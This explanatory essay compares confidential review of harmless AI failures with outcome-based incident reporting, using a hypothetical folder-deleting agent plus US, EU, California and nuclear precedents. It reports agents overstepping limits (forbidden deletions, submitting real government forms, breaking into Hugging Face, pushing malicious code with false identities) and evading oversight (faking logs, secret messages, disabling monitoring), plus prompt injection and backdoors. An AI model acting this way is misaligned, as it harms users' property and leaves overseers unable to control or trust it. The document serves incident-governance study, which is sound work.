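# Confidential review of harmless AI failures compared with outcome-based incident reporting

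## Two ways to find problems in an AI system already in use

AI incident reporting is the collection of information about events in which an AI system caused harm or could have. Companies, regulators and public databases all collect this information, and most official definitions of an incident start from a bad result, such as an injury, a loss of property or a service outage. Outcome-based reporting waits for such a result. Process-focused review examines how a system and its safeguards behaved, whatever the result, and proposals for it usually promise confidentiality so that people will come forward. Whether confidential process-focused review finds more problems in AI systems already in use than outcome-based reporting is an empirical question, but it is harder to answer than it looks because the two approaches differ in several ways at once.

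### A deleted folder

In a hypothetical case, an accounting firm uses an AI agent to clear duplicate files from its shared drive. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task by acting on its own, in this case a language model connected to software that can move and delete files. The office manager tells it to leave the folder with last year's tax returns alone. Twenty minutes into the job, the agent deletes that folder. The firm's backup software detects the loss and restores everything within minutes. The manager sees a notice about it on her screen and goes back to work.

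A safeguard is anything that stops a wrong action or limits its consequences, such as a limit on the agent's permissions, a request for human confirmation, a monitor, or a backup. The backup worked, so the deletion was a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not.

Under an outcome-based scheme, the manager would open a form with questions about injury, loss and the people affected, and would have nothing to enter. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), the EU AI Act also requires reports only of serious incidents, such as a death or serious harm to property. Nobody files a report, so the agent's vendor does not learn that its product deleted a protected folder, and neither do the other customers, whose agents run with the same settings. The vendor may hear of the fault only when an agent deletes files at a firm whose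 backup lapsed months ago. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, include a similar loss among the real harms so far, in which an AI system accidentally deleted all of a company's code.

A confidential process-focused review can start from the deletion alone. The manager sends a short account to a reviewer, who knows her name but shares it with no one. The reviewer asks for the transcript, which records the agent's inputs and outputs, the tools it used and, where the vendor keeps it, its written reasoning. Then the reviewer looks for the permission, instruction or check that failed.

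*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) divides the possible causes into system factors, such as training data and the developer's standing instructions; contextual factors, meaning the task, the tools and the available information; and cognitive errors, meaning breakdowns in how the agent observes, interprets, decides or acts. The paper lists excessive tool access as one cause, and it is the most obvious explanation for the deleted folder, since an agent assigned to remove duplicates had permission to delete anything on the drive. But the transcript might show a different cause. The scaffolding, the code that passes text between the model and its tools, may have cut the manager's instruction out of a long session. The folder may have had a different name from the one she used. Or the agent may have had the instruction in plain view and deleted the folder anyway,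 which would be the most worrying explanation because a clearer instruction would not have helped.

In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) argue that the main fix belongs outside the model. The model could propose a deletion, but separate software or a person would have to authorise it. They present no measurements to support this. Still, the proposal fits the folder case well, because nothing checked the model's mistaken action before it changed the firm's files.

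Such a review depends on good records. Ezell and colleagues want investigators to have activity logs, system documentation and details of the tools. They also warn against taking a model's written reasoning at face value, because experiments have found that a model penalised in training for reasoning about cheating can learn to hide the behaviour. Review also takes time. The backup restored the folder, and a sceptic could fairly say that spending a day on that failure leaves less time for a case where someone lost something. Sidhu and colleagues record the same worry about wider reporting duties, which mean more work for the people who file reports and those who read them.

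### Four choices in one comparison

*How to deal with an AI near-miss* (Shrishak, 2023), published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in May 2023, was an early proposal to collect AI near misses. Shrishak objected that catalogues of AI incidents relied on media reports and so did nothing to prevent the incidents. He wanted developers and deployers to have incentives to share near misses through voluntary, confidential and non-punitive reporting like aviation's. Others had already made the comparison with aviation, including the World Economic Forum in *How can the aviation industry make AI safer?* (2022).

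A scheme that looks at near misses need not be voluntary, confidential or non-punitive, and it can have any one of these properties without the others. The two paths in the deleted folder example differ in at least four ways. A review can begin with harm or with behaviour. A member of staff, software that searches the records, a victim, or an outsider such as a journalist may notice the event. The scheme's designers must also decide who may see the report, and whether its purpose is to learn from the event or to blame someone for it.

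The manager noticed the deletion because the backup software showed her a notice. Without the notice, perhaps only a search of the transcripts would have found it. But automated search can miss problems too. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of incidents in deployed generative AI cloud services, in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Those incidents include more than agents overstepping their instructions, so the share may be different for that kind of failure.

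With a confidential report, unlike an anonymous one, the reviewer knows who wrote it and can call that person to ask for the transcript. The author's name is hidden from everyone else, but the lessons can still be published. Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, argues in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?* that AI reports should stay confidential while their lessons become public by default, as happens with the reports that American pilots file.

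Purpose may be the hardest of the four to compromise on. Wei and Heim examined reporting in nine safety-critical American industries and describe systems that pursue both learning and accountability as rare, because the two aims tend to need opposite designs. People who expect a fine will not submit many reports to a voluntary scheme that sends them straight to a regulator. Wei and Heim suggest building a separate system for each aim.

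Evidence about one of these choices does not settle another. Suppose the agent's vendor runs an automated search over all its transcripts and finds ten times as many forbidden deletions as customers had reported. That is a good reason to search transcripts, but it does not support confidentiality, since the search would have found the same deletions even if the vendor had published them all. Or suppose a promise of confidentiality doubles the number of reports from staff. The vendor then knows that the promise increases reporting, but it still does not know whether to review behaviour or wait for harm, because staff may have become more willing to report harmful events too.

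Designers can also combine these choices in other ways. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes using both mandatory and voluntary reports. The Federation of American Scientists published a plan for a voluntary hub that borrows from aviation's confidential reporting system and cybersecurity's list of known vulnerabilities. It would be hard to attribute a finding about either design to a single feature.

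### Detection, reporting, investigation, publication

In everyday speech, "reporting" covers four different things that can happen after an event. Detection means that someone responsible for the system discovers the event. Reporting, in the narrower sense, means telling the people whose job is to act on it. Investigation means finding out why it happened, and publication means telling the outside world. Under the outcome-based scheme, the folder's deletion was detected but not reported, investigated or published.

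*Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses "incident reporting" only for a formal notification to a government body. It uses "information sharing" for the continuing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers and governments. Most people would call the manager's note to a confidential reviewer a report, but its purpose is closer to information sharing.

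OpenAI's scheme of September 2026, which covers failures from training and testing, keeps the stages separate. Any employee may flag a case of what the company calls misalignment, meaning behaviour at odds with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, the safety and alignment teams then investigate and assess whether the case warrants disclosure. The company aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve. It set no timetable for complex cases, which are arguably the ones outsiders would most want to read. OpenAI began with six published reports and warned readers not to infer from them how often such behaviour occurs. The warning is right because the reports cover only the events that passed all four stages, however many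 staff flagged.

An incident can also be reported without leading to an independent investigation or shared lessons. When OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing, OpenAI notified the EU authorities. But *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, points out that EU rules require neither an independent external investigation nor the routine sharing of lessons with other developers. California officials said the incident fell below the state's reporting threshold.

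### What "finds more" can mean

One method may find more events than another, more kinds of failure, or the same failures sooner. A method can do better on one of these measures without doing better on the others, so a claim that review "finds more" is of little use unless readers know which one the claimant measured.

For events, the natural measure is the capture rate, the share of all events of a kind that a method finds. Suppose the vendor's agents delete forbidden folders 200 times in a month across all customers. If complaints reveal 5 of these deletions and a transcript search finds 150, the capture rates are 2.5% and 75%. In practice, nobody knows the total, so researchers have to estimate it or run several methods over the same cases and compare what each one missed. The capture rate also depends on how events are counted. Sidhu and colleagues leave it as an open problem whether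 a recurring failure is one incident or many, and people must check alerts from automated monitors before counting any of them as finds.

All 150 deletions found by the search might come from a single excessive permission, while thirty reports from customers' staff could cover six different faults, including one nobody had thought to search for. The search would then have found far more events but fewer kinds of failure, and a vendor deciding what to repair would probably learn more from the thirty reports. Kasneci and Kasneci argue that many of the most consequential failures in deployed systems look like ordinary work, plausible enough for users and organisations to accept them as normal. If so, neither staff nor a search for known patterns will find them easily, and finding many familiar events is weak evidence that a method can find unfamiliar ones.

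Detection lag, the time between an event and its discovery by those responsible, measures how early a method finds problems. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by the co-founder of a security company, gives two figures in its discussion of agents in training and evaluation. It reports that a fabricated tip an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days, and that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach there. Only the first figure is a detection lag. The second runs until notification, so it may include time in which OpenAI already knew about the breach. In the case of the deleted folder, the firm discovered the problem within minutes, while the vendor, under the outcome-based scheme, still has not discovered it.

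### Customer use, internal use and tests

A deployed system is one that people use for real work. That includes use by a customer, such as the accounting firm, and use by the vendor's own engineers if they run the same agent on the company's code, because the files are real and a failed safeguard would cause real losses. Rules and research do not always use this boundary. Sidhu and colleagues discuss monitoring only in production environments, while GovAI recommends that reporting duties extend to internal use, training and evaluation.

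There is little evidence from deployed systems. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for tracking near misses in AI. NIST (2026) recorded repeated calls for guidance on field studies and incident monitoring in its report on monitoring after deployment. Many of the detailed accounts from 2026 come from systems being trained or tested. The key practices in the US government's October 2026 guidance also mainly address organisations that train or evaluate agents, though they can also apply to deployers, as National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains.

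Incidents during testing are still informative, because the same failure can matter just as much in use. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes a model that Anthropic was testing on a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy would not load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted its answers there. It did this in both May and August. The department received 20 unfinished visa applications in all and processed none of them, and there was no known harm. But the model had used a real system in place of an unavailable one without permission, and an agent working for a customer could do the same whenever a page fails to load.

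Tests of this sort can reveal a kind of failure that nobody had looked for, but their failure rates are a poor guide to the rates in customer use because the conditions can differ. In some of Anthropic's other tests, according to the TechRadar piece, the models had been told that they were in an offline simulation, but a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner had left the machines connected to the live internet. A customer such as an accounting firm does not tell its agent that its files are simulated.

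## How events without harm are defined and classified

The accounting firm got its tax folder back, so the agent's deletion hurt no one. Some official definitions still count the deletion as an incident, others put it in a lesser category, and several laws don't require anyone to report it. The definition determines which events people record, so it also affects any comparison between methods of finding them.

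### From hazard to harm

Wei and Heim divide the development of an incident into four stages. A hazard is a condition of the system that could lead to harm. A situation is the combination of the system and outside circumstances in which the hazard matters. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, and a harm event is one that caused harm. They call hazards and situations "issues" and use "incident" only for near misses and harm events.

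In the folder case, the agent's unlimited permission to delete files was a hazard from the day the firm installed it. The situation arose when the manager started the agent on a drive that held a folder it had to leave alone, and the deletion was the near miss.

A deployed agent did cause harm at PocketOS, which provides software to automotive businesses. According to IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?*, the agent encountered mismatched credentials during a routine task in May and responded by deleting an entire production database and its backups. The chief executive claimed that the agent had blanket permission to run deletion commands without user confirmation. If he is right, PocketOS had the same hazard as the accounting firm, and the main difference was that its agent could also reach the backups.

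Different people can see different stages. A customer may notice a deletion, but Wei and Heim point out that only outside experts or red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) may be able to discover some hazards and situations. They suggest these people may need their own reporting channel. They also warn that a channel open to every kind of issue can fill up with ordinary product complaints.

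Deciding whether an event "could have caused harm" requires a judgement about something that did not happen, and Wei and Heim do not claim that their working definition is ready for use. The definition also has no obvious place for unsafe behaviour that never came close to causing harm. Suppose the manager had told the agent to leave an empty folder alone, and the agent had deleted it. Nothing of value could have been lost, so the event would hardly be a near miss. Yet the agent would have ignored the same instruction in the same way, and an engineer trying to fix the agent would learn roughly as much from the empty folder as from the full one.

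### Definitions that start from harm

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has a stricter definition of an AI incident, which Ezell and colleagues quote in full. The development, use or malfunction of an AI system must lead, directly or indirectly, to one of four harms: injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of human rights or of certain legal protections, or harm to property, communities or the environment. An event that causes none of these harms is not an incident, even if it came close to causing one, but it can still be an "AI hazard", which the OECD defines as an event, circumstance or series of events that could plausibly lead to an incident.

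The OECD uses "hazard" much more widely than Wei and Heim do. Its term covers both an excessive permission that no agent has ever used and a deletion that a backup reversed. A count of hazards under the OECD's definition may therefore mix conditions with events. That makes it hard to calculate a capture rate, which requires a count of events of one kind.

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, includes harmless events more readily. It defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. CSET developed labels for the database's cases that distinguish between harm that occurred, near misses (where tangible harm was imminent) and issues (where the risk was less immediate). Both organisations would probably classify the folder case as a near miss, provided an editor accepted the loss of tax records as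 harm to property.

A definition that includes near misses has little effect if the people who apply it never see any, and few such events reach the database. Ezell and colleagues note that both the database and the OECD's own monitor draw on news articles, and a journalist is unlikely to hear about a folder that was missing for a few minutes.

SecurityWeek reported that a US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) exercise on AI security incidents covered events that "actually or imminently jeopardize" a system or its information, so a close call could qualify. But the event also had to disrupt the system's behaviour and require intervention. An agent that deletes the wrong folder and carries on with its task might not qualify, because it shows no obvious disruption.

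### The US definition of a control incident

On 16 October 2026, NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency published ten voluntary key practices for handling incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents. The document's central term is "SI control incident". MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* explains that SI stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI.

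According to National Law Review, a control incident occurs when one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. The policies can be explicit or implicit, but they must be meant to set the limits of the task or ensure human oversight. The definition requires neither harm nor an outside victim. Deleting the folder fits this definition if the deletion was significant, because the manager had set a limit and nobody had told the agent to cross it. Restoring the files from backup does not affect the classification, which depends on what the agent did.

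The agencies distinguish a control incident, in which the AI system is the source of the trouble, from the legal definition of a cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system or its information is the target. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's servers. The document's examples from outside computer security include operating physical machinery in unauthorised ways, contacting outsiders without permission, exploiting a weakness that a person left by mistake, and making unauthorised payments. An agent could do several of these without hurting anyone.

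The agencies separately define a "control near-miss" as an event that did not become a control incident but presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. This differs from Wei and Heim's near miss, which is close to harm rather than to a loss of control. If the drive's own software had refused the agent's command to delete the folder, the event would probably have been a control near-miss. Once the agent had deleted the folder, a control incident had occurred, even though the firm came to no harm. Finding control near-misses requires a record of failed attempts, so the agencies ask operators to preserve rejected actions and tool calls as far as an investigation needs them.

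Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026 show how much the OECD and US definitions can differ. *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion piece in Eurasia Review, reports that agents given a cybersecurity challenge took unauthorised actions against real projects and people in 10 of 122 runs. One agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and investigators found no harm from any of the runs. Under the OECD definition, these events are hazards at most. Under the US definition, the attempt to insert the code looks like a control incident because the agent had already left its task. The institute had allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards, so the results don't show how often ordinary products would fail.

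The same opinion piece proposes a common record for near misses, with entries for the assignment, the boundary the agent crossed, the evidence, the containment and the effects. Harm would be one entry, and an event without harm would still get a record.

The word "significant" makes the US definition imprecise. The practices include severity scoring, but two operators could easily set different thresholds, and the one with the higher threshold would appear to have the safer agents. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, CISA said the document mainly covers pre-deployment agents with reduced safeguards and other high-risk systems that are not public, so an accounting firm would be using a definition written mainly for other kinds of systems.

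### Why the US definition leaves out prompt injection

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read, such as an email or a web page. Ezell and colleagues discuss EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. An email with hidden instructions could lead the assistant to reveal private data without the user doing anything. Researchers reported the flaw and Microsoft addressed it.

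The US agencies count an action as uninstructed only if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the agent to take it. An agent that obeys an attacker's hidden instruction is still following an instruction, so the agencies do not treat prompt injection as the primary cause of a control incident. They apply the same rule to a model that someone has deliberately backdoored, or altered to misbehave when it receives a signal.

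The exclusion narrows the focus to whether, as National Law Review puts it, the agent itself departed from its mandate. The answer affects what engineers would try to fix. After a prompt injection, they would examine how the system filters what it reads and how readily it acts on outside text. If the agent deleted something without being told to, they would look for what made the deletion likely in its training, task or permissions. NIST may divide its wider guidance in a similar way. MeriTalk reports that the agency is considering one part for cybersecurity incidents involving AI and possibly another for misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions.

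An opinion piece in TechRadar by an executive of the security company Mitiga calls the exclusion a blind spot, because agents do the same damage to organisations whoever gave the instruction. But many of the excluded events should still count as cybersecurity incidents, and the practices ask organisations to meet their legal duties to report those.

In practice, someone has to investigate an event before they can classify it. If a scanned invoice on the accounting firm's drive had contained hidden text telling the agent to delete the tax folder, the manager would have seen the same notice from the backup software. She could find out where the instruction came from only by reading the transcript. If a reporting form accepted only control incidents, she would have to determine the cause before filing a report, which she is in no position to do.

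### California's threshold and the Hugging Face breach

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models, the most powerful AI models, to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. The California State Assembly's analysis of the bill and the law firm O'Melveny's description of the enacted law list three categories that depend on harm, in nearly the same words. The first is unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, if it results in death or bodily injury. The second is harm from a materialised catastrophic risk, and the third is loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. The law reserves "catastrophic" for events on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage.

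A further category in the California definition covers the only kind of harmless event that the definition clearly includes, in which a model uses deceptive techniques against its own developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must show a materially increased catastrophic risk, and it does not count if it happened in an evaluation designed to elicit it. Maginative's *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements* gives the example of a developer who finds during routine testing that a system gives deceptive answers about how well its safety controls work.

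In California, a developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, according to the text of the reporting section on Counsel Stack. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Members of the public may also file reports, and the form includes a question about whether the incident involved internal use of a model. Individual reports are exempt from the state's public records law, but from 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary without names.

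In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. A spokesperson for the office later told the site that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". In these remarks, neither said which part of the definition the breach failed to meet.

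According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the law covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and expressly excludes the kind of evaluation that OpenAI was running. The point about injury is clearly correct for the three categories that depend on harm. The agents' escape was a loss of control in the ordinary sense, but nobody died or was physically hurt.

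The point about evaluations is less certain. The exclusion is part of the deception category and applies to evaluations designed to elicit deception, but OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. METR, a non-profit that studies AI risks, later found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs, Mission Local reported. Faking logs looks much like deceiving the developer. METR released its findings in late August, after the hearing, so Snow could not have drawn on the published report. The state might still have concluded that the faked logs did not show a materially increased catastrophic risk.

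The breach was not harmless. The agents used stolen credentials to get into another company's systems, and Hugging Face had to shut the intrusion down itself. California's threshold therefore excludes more than near misses, since a real break-in can fall below it if nobody is physically injured and the damage is not catastrophic.

Exemptions in reporting laws can exclude more in practice than their wording suggests. Wei and Heim cite research on American data breach laws, some of which exempted encrypted data. Companies under those laws did not report breaches even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. The study measured complaints rather than reports, but its findings are a reason to draft any exemption for evaluations narrowly.

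OpenAI has asked California to change the law. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the company's proposal that developers should monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. The word "could" means the proposal would cover events without harm. It still requires a third party, though, so an agent that interferes only with its developer's own systems would not obviously qualify. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that California's attorney general has pointed to such a case, disclosed by OpenAI in October, in which agents in internal use were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

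California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports the state's allegation that the breach was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. The claims rest on public nuisance and unfair business practices, which do not depend on SB 53's threshold, so a company can be sued over an event it had no duty to report. OpenAI replied that the state had singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and it pointed to the framework it has since created to identify when agents depart from the company's instructions or goals.

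### New York and the European Union

New York's legislature passed a broader definition in its RAISE Act of 2025. Besides actual critical harm, it covered several kinds of event that gave evidence of an increased risk of such harm, including a model acting without a user's request, the escape of a model's weights, and a critical failure of technical controls. A harmless escape from a test environment could have qualified. The governor then negotiated amendments that brought the law much closer to California's, though with a deadline of 72 hours instead of California's 15 days. If New York interprets its final definition as California has interpreted its own, the definition will exclude most harmless events, and the shorter deadline will apply to few cases.

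The EU AI Act's reporting duty covers "serious incidents", in which the bad result must actually have happened, so a near miss does not qualify. These incidents are death or serious harm to a person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of the EU laws that protect fundamental rights (even without physical injury), and serious harm to property or the environment. Wei and Heim single out the Act for combining safety and rights in one reporting requirement, since most of the systems they examined do not handle both. A company can file an incomplete first report and add its findings later, which suits AI failures whose causes take time to establish.

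The Act's code of practice sets more detailed commitments for developers of the most capable general-purpose models. They commit to reporting serious cybersecurity breaches within five days, including cyberattacks and the copying of a model's weights, even by the model itself. This may be why OpenAI notified the EU authorities of the Hugging Face breach, which California did not require it to report. The code would not cover the folder incident, which involved no security breach.

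The code's third draft also asked companies for the chain of events behind an incident and an analysis of its root causes. Ezell and colleagues objected that the EU had not explained how to do such an analysis or what information to use. A developer could comply by submitting a paragraph that blames a software error, and a regulator would have few grounds for rejecting it.

### Classifying by cause and recovery

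Near misses all end without harm, so sorting them by severity reveals little. Even for accidents, severity can hide differences in their causes. Ezell and colleagues borrow an example of two crashes that involved the same autonomous vehicle and caused similar harm, one after unexpected braking and the other after a misidentified stop sign. Classifying by harm groups the two crashes together, although an engineer would have to fix a different problem in each.

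Tjerk van der Schaaf, a safety researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology, built a near-miss model for chemical plants in the early 1990s. In his model, a technical, organisational or human failure creates a dangerous situation. If the plant's planned defences are adequate, operations return to normal. If they are not, the incident develops further. Van der Schaaf calls it a near miss if someone recovers the situation in time, and an accident if no one does. An investigator therefore has to find out what stopped the event as well as what caused it.

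On a strict reading of his model, the deleted folder is not a near miss, because the backup was a planned defence and worked as intended. It would be a near miss if the backup had failed and a bookkeeper had happened to keep a copy on her laptop. Most other definitions group these two cases together, but a vendor should separate them, because a successful backup is evidence that a safeguard works and a lucky recovery is not.

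The Eindhoven classification, which grew out of the same work, provides codes for the causes. An investigator draws a tree of the events that led to the incident, follows each branch back to a root cause, and gives every root cause a code. The tree for a near miss also has a branch for the recovery. The main groups of codes are technical, organisational and human. The human codes cover slips in routine actions, mistakes in applying rules, and gaps in knowledge. A version for hospitals adds factors related to the patient. One event usually receives several codes, and none depends on how severe the outcome was.

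AI agents fit awkwardly into these groups. The excessive permission on the firm's drive is a technical fault in the design, and the absence of any rule about protected folders is an organisational one. But if the agent could clearly see the manager's instruction and deleted the folder anyway, "technical" is too broad to be useful, and the human codes don't fit because they describe people.

Ezell and colleagues use the term "cognitive errors" to classify failures by the step at which the agent went wrong. The labels describe visible behaviour, without assuming that an agent thinks as a person does. If an agent in a long session missed a manager's instruction not to delete a folder, the error lies in observation. If it registered the instruction and chose to delete the folder anyway, the error lies in decision-making.

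A cognitive error is the cause closest to the event, but in this framework it always has system or contextual factors behind it. An investigator who concludes that "the agent made a bad decision" still has to identify those factors. Aviation investigators use a similar approach, tracing a pilot's error back through cockpit conditions to supervision and company management.

The boundaries between these categories are not firm. Ezell and colleagues give the example of an agent's reward function, the formula that scores its behaviour in training, which is part of the system but expresses a goal that comes from the task. They advise investigators to choose whichever category best helps them find a repair. This is sensible when fixing a single fault, but it is a problem for anyone counting causes across companies, because two investigators could follow the advice and still code the same fault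 differently. Before comparing such counts, researchers would need to have several people code the same incidents independently and measure how often they agree.

Causes also become harder to establish as records disappear. According to Ezell and colleagues, in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. OpenAI and Anthropic also offered some approved customers agreements to store no data by default. If a customer on the default terms notices a missing folder after six weeks, an investigator can still record that it is missing but may have no transcript to help explain why.

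### The deleted folder under four schemes

The table applies four of these schemes to the deletion as it happened and to two variations. In the first, the backup had lapsed and the firm lost its records. In the second, the backup worked, but the agent was following instructions hidden in a scanned invoice.

| Scheme | As it happened | Backup had lapsed | Hidden text gave the order |
|---|---|---|---|
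| Wei and Heim | Near miss | Harm event | Near miss, but a security matter, which they treat separately |
| OECD | AI hazard | AI incident (harm to property) | AI hazard |
| US key practices | Control incident, if significant | Control incident, if significant | Not a control incident |
| Ezell and colleagues | Excessive tool access, plus any cognitive error the transcript reveals | The same causes | Excessive tool access and an insecure source of information |

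The agent does the same thing in the first two cases, but Wei and Heim's label and the OECD's label change because both depend on whether the firm lost anything. The US label and the list of causes stay the same. In the case with the hidden text, the OECD's label is the same as for the original deletion, but the US label no longer applies and the list of causes is longer.

These differences can produce very different totals from the same records. Suppose backups had reversed all 200 forbidden deletions in the earlier example of a vendor's month. The vendor would have had no incidents under the OECD's definition and as many as 200 under the US definition, depending on what counts as significant. An investigator using Ezell and colleagues' framework might trace all 200 deletions to one excessive permission.

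## What harmless events can reveal about future harm

A vendor that keeps good records can count how often its agents delete folders they aren't allowed to delete. It would rather know how often a customer will permanently lose files, but that may not have happened yet. Statisticians can estimate the rate of an event that nobody has seen, and data on harmless events can improve the estimate if the vendor also knows how often its safeguards fail.

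### What a clean record proves

Suppose the agents have completed 10,000 tasks and no customer has lost anything. If each task independently has the same probability p of causing harm, the chance of n harmless tasks in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance is 5%. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because ln 0.05 ≈ −3. So after 10,000 harmless tasks, the harm rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000. A vendor would need about three million harmless tasks to rule out a rate above one in a million with the same confidence.

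A record without accidents can prove little about safety, as nuclear power illustrates. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, put the world's experience at about 15,000 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year is one reactor-year). That record includes five core-damage accidents, in which part of the fuel melts. Under international guidelines, new plants should have at most one such accident in 100,000 reactor-years. At that rate, there would have been an 86% chance of none so far. At ten times that rate, the chance would still have been 22%, so even a perfect record could hardly have distinguished a very safe industry from a much less safe one.

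### Adding the precursors

A precursor is an event that is a step on a known path to a worse one, such as a forbidden deletion that the backup reverses. Suppose a reviewer reads the transcripts of the 10,000 tasks and finds 50 such deletions. If the backup fails 1 time in 100, the expected number of harmful events is 50 × 1/100, or 0.5 in 10,000 tasks. This is a best estimate, while the earlier figure of 3 was the highest plausible rate given the clean record.

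The estimate depends mostly on how often the backup fails. It is 5 harms in 10,000 if the backup fails once in 10 times, but 0.05 in 10,000 if it fails once in 1,000 times. Chance variation in the count of 50 could change the estimate by only about a third in either direction.

The backup worked after all 50 deletions, so by the same rule its failure rate could be as high as 3/50, or 6%. Multiplying 6% by 50 in 10,000 gives 3 in 10,000, the same bound the vendor had before anyone opened a transcript. A tighter bound requires separate evidence about the backup. The vendor could delete test folders on purpose and try to restore them, and about 300 successes in a row would bring the upper bound on the failure rate down to 1%.

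Those tests would have to resemble the real deletions. Firms that give an agent unlimited permissions may also be the ones that let their backups lapse. If so, backups would fail more often after forbidden deletions than they do on average. The reviewer may also have missed some deletions, though researchers can estimate how many by comparing the results of overlapping methods. The estimate also leaves out other paths to harm, such as an agent emailing the tax records to a stranger, which no backup could reverse.

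### How the nuclear regulator scores a near miss

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has made this kind of calculation for power reactors since 1979. *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (Sattison, 2004) traces the NRC's Accident Sequence Precursor Program to a review committee that asked in 1978 for more use of operating data. The accident at Three Mile Island the next year made the work urgent, because the agency wanted to know how close other plants had come to a similar accident.

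The programme starts from reports that plants must file by law when a safety function fails or degrades, or when the plant departs from the terms of its licence. Sattison calls compliance "virtually absolute" because NRC inspectors work permanently at every site and the penalties are severe. The plants are not promised confidentiality, and the agency publishes its detailed analyses. The programme therefore supports reviewing harmless events, but it is not evidence for confidential reporting.

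The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) describes the steps. A contractor screens the reports and discards about 85% of them. For each event that needs a detailed analysis, an analyst starts with a computer model of the plant, which contains the sequences of failures that could end in core damage and the probability of each step. The analyst marks the equipment that failed in the event as failed in the model, leaves the other equipment at its usual probability of failure, and considers whether the crew could have repaired or worked around the fault. The analyst then uses the model to calculate the probability that the event would have ended in core damage.

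If an event upset the reactor, such as a loss of outside power, the analyst calculates the probability that core damage would follow, called the conditional core damage probability. If a component was only unable to work for a time, the analyst calculates how much this raised the probability of core damage over that period. In general, an event is a precursor if the result is at least one in a million, and a "significant" precursor if it is at least one in a thousand. For events that upset the reactor, the threshold for a precursor can be higher at some plants.

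The method requires failure rates for the safeguards from a separate source. In the first analyses, according to Sattison, the NRC's analysts counted the failures they could find in operating records and estimated how many times each safety function had been called on, in tests as well as in operation. Regular testing makes this possible, because a standby pump that nobody ever started would have no performance record.

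Analysts also search for faults that overlapped. In one of the NRC's examples, an emergency generator fails its monthly test, and investigators conclude that it could not have worked at any time since the previous test. A second generator was out for planned maintenance for five days of that month. Neither fact is alarming alone, but together they mean the plant had neither generator for five days. Analysts can miss overlaps because plants do not usually have to report the failure of one component when a duplicate was available.

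### What the programme has found

Analysts examined about 19,400 reports covering 1969 to 1979 and identified 169 precursors. From these they estimated 2.3 cases of severe core damage per 1,000 reactor-years, according to Sattison. The estimate for 1980 and 1981 was 0.16 per 1,000. He attributes the drop to better equipment and added protection, but warns against reading longer trends from the programme's reports because the selection rules and models changed often.

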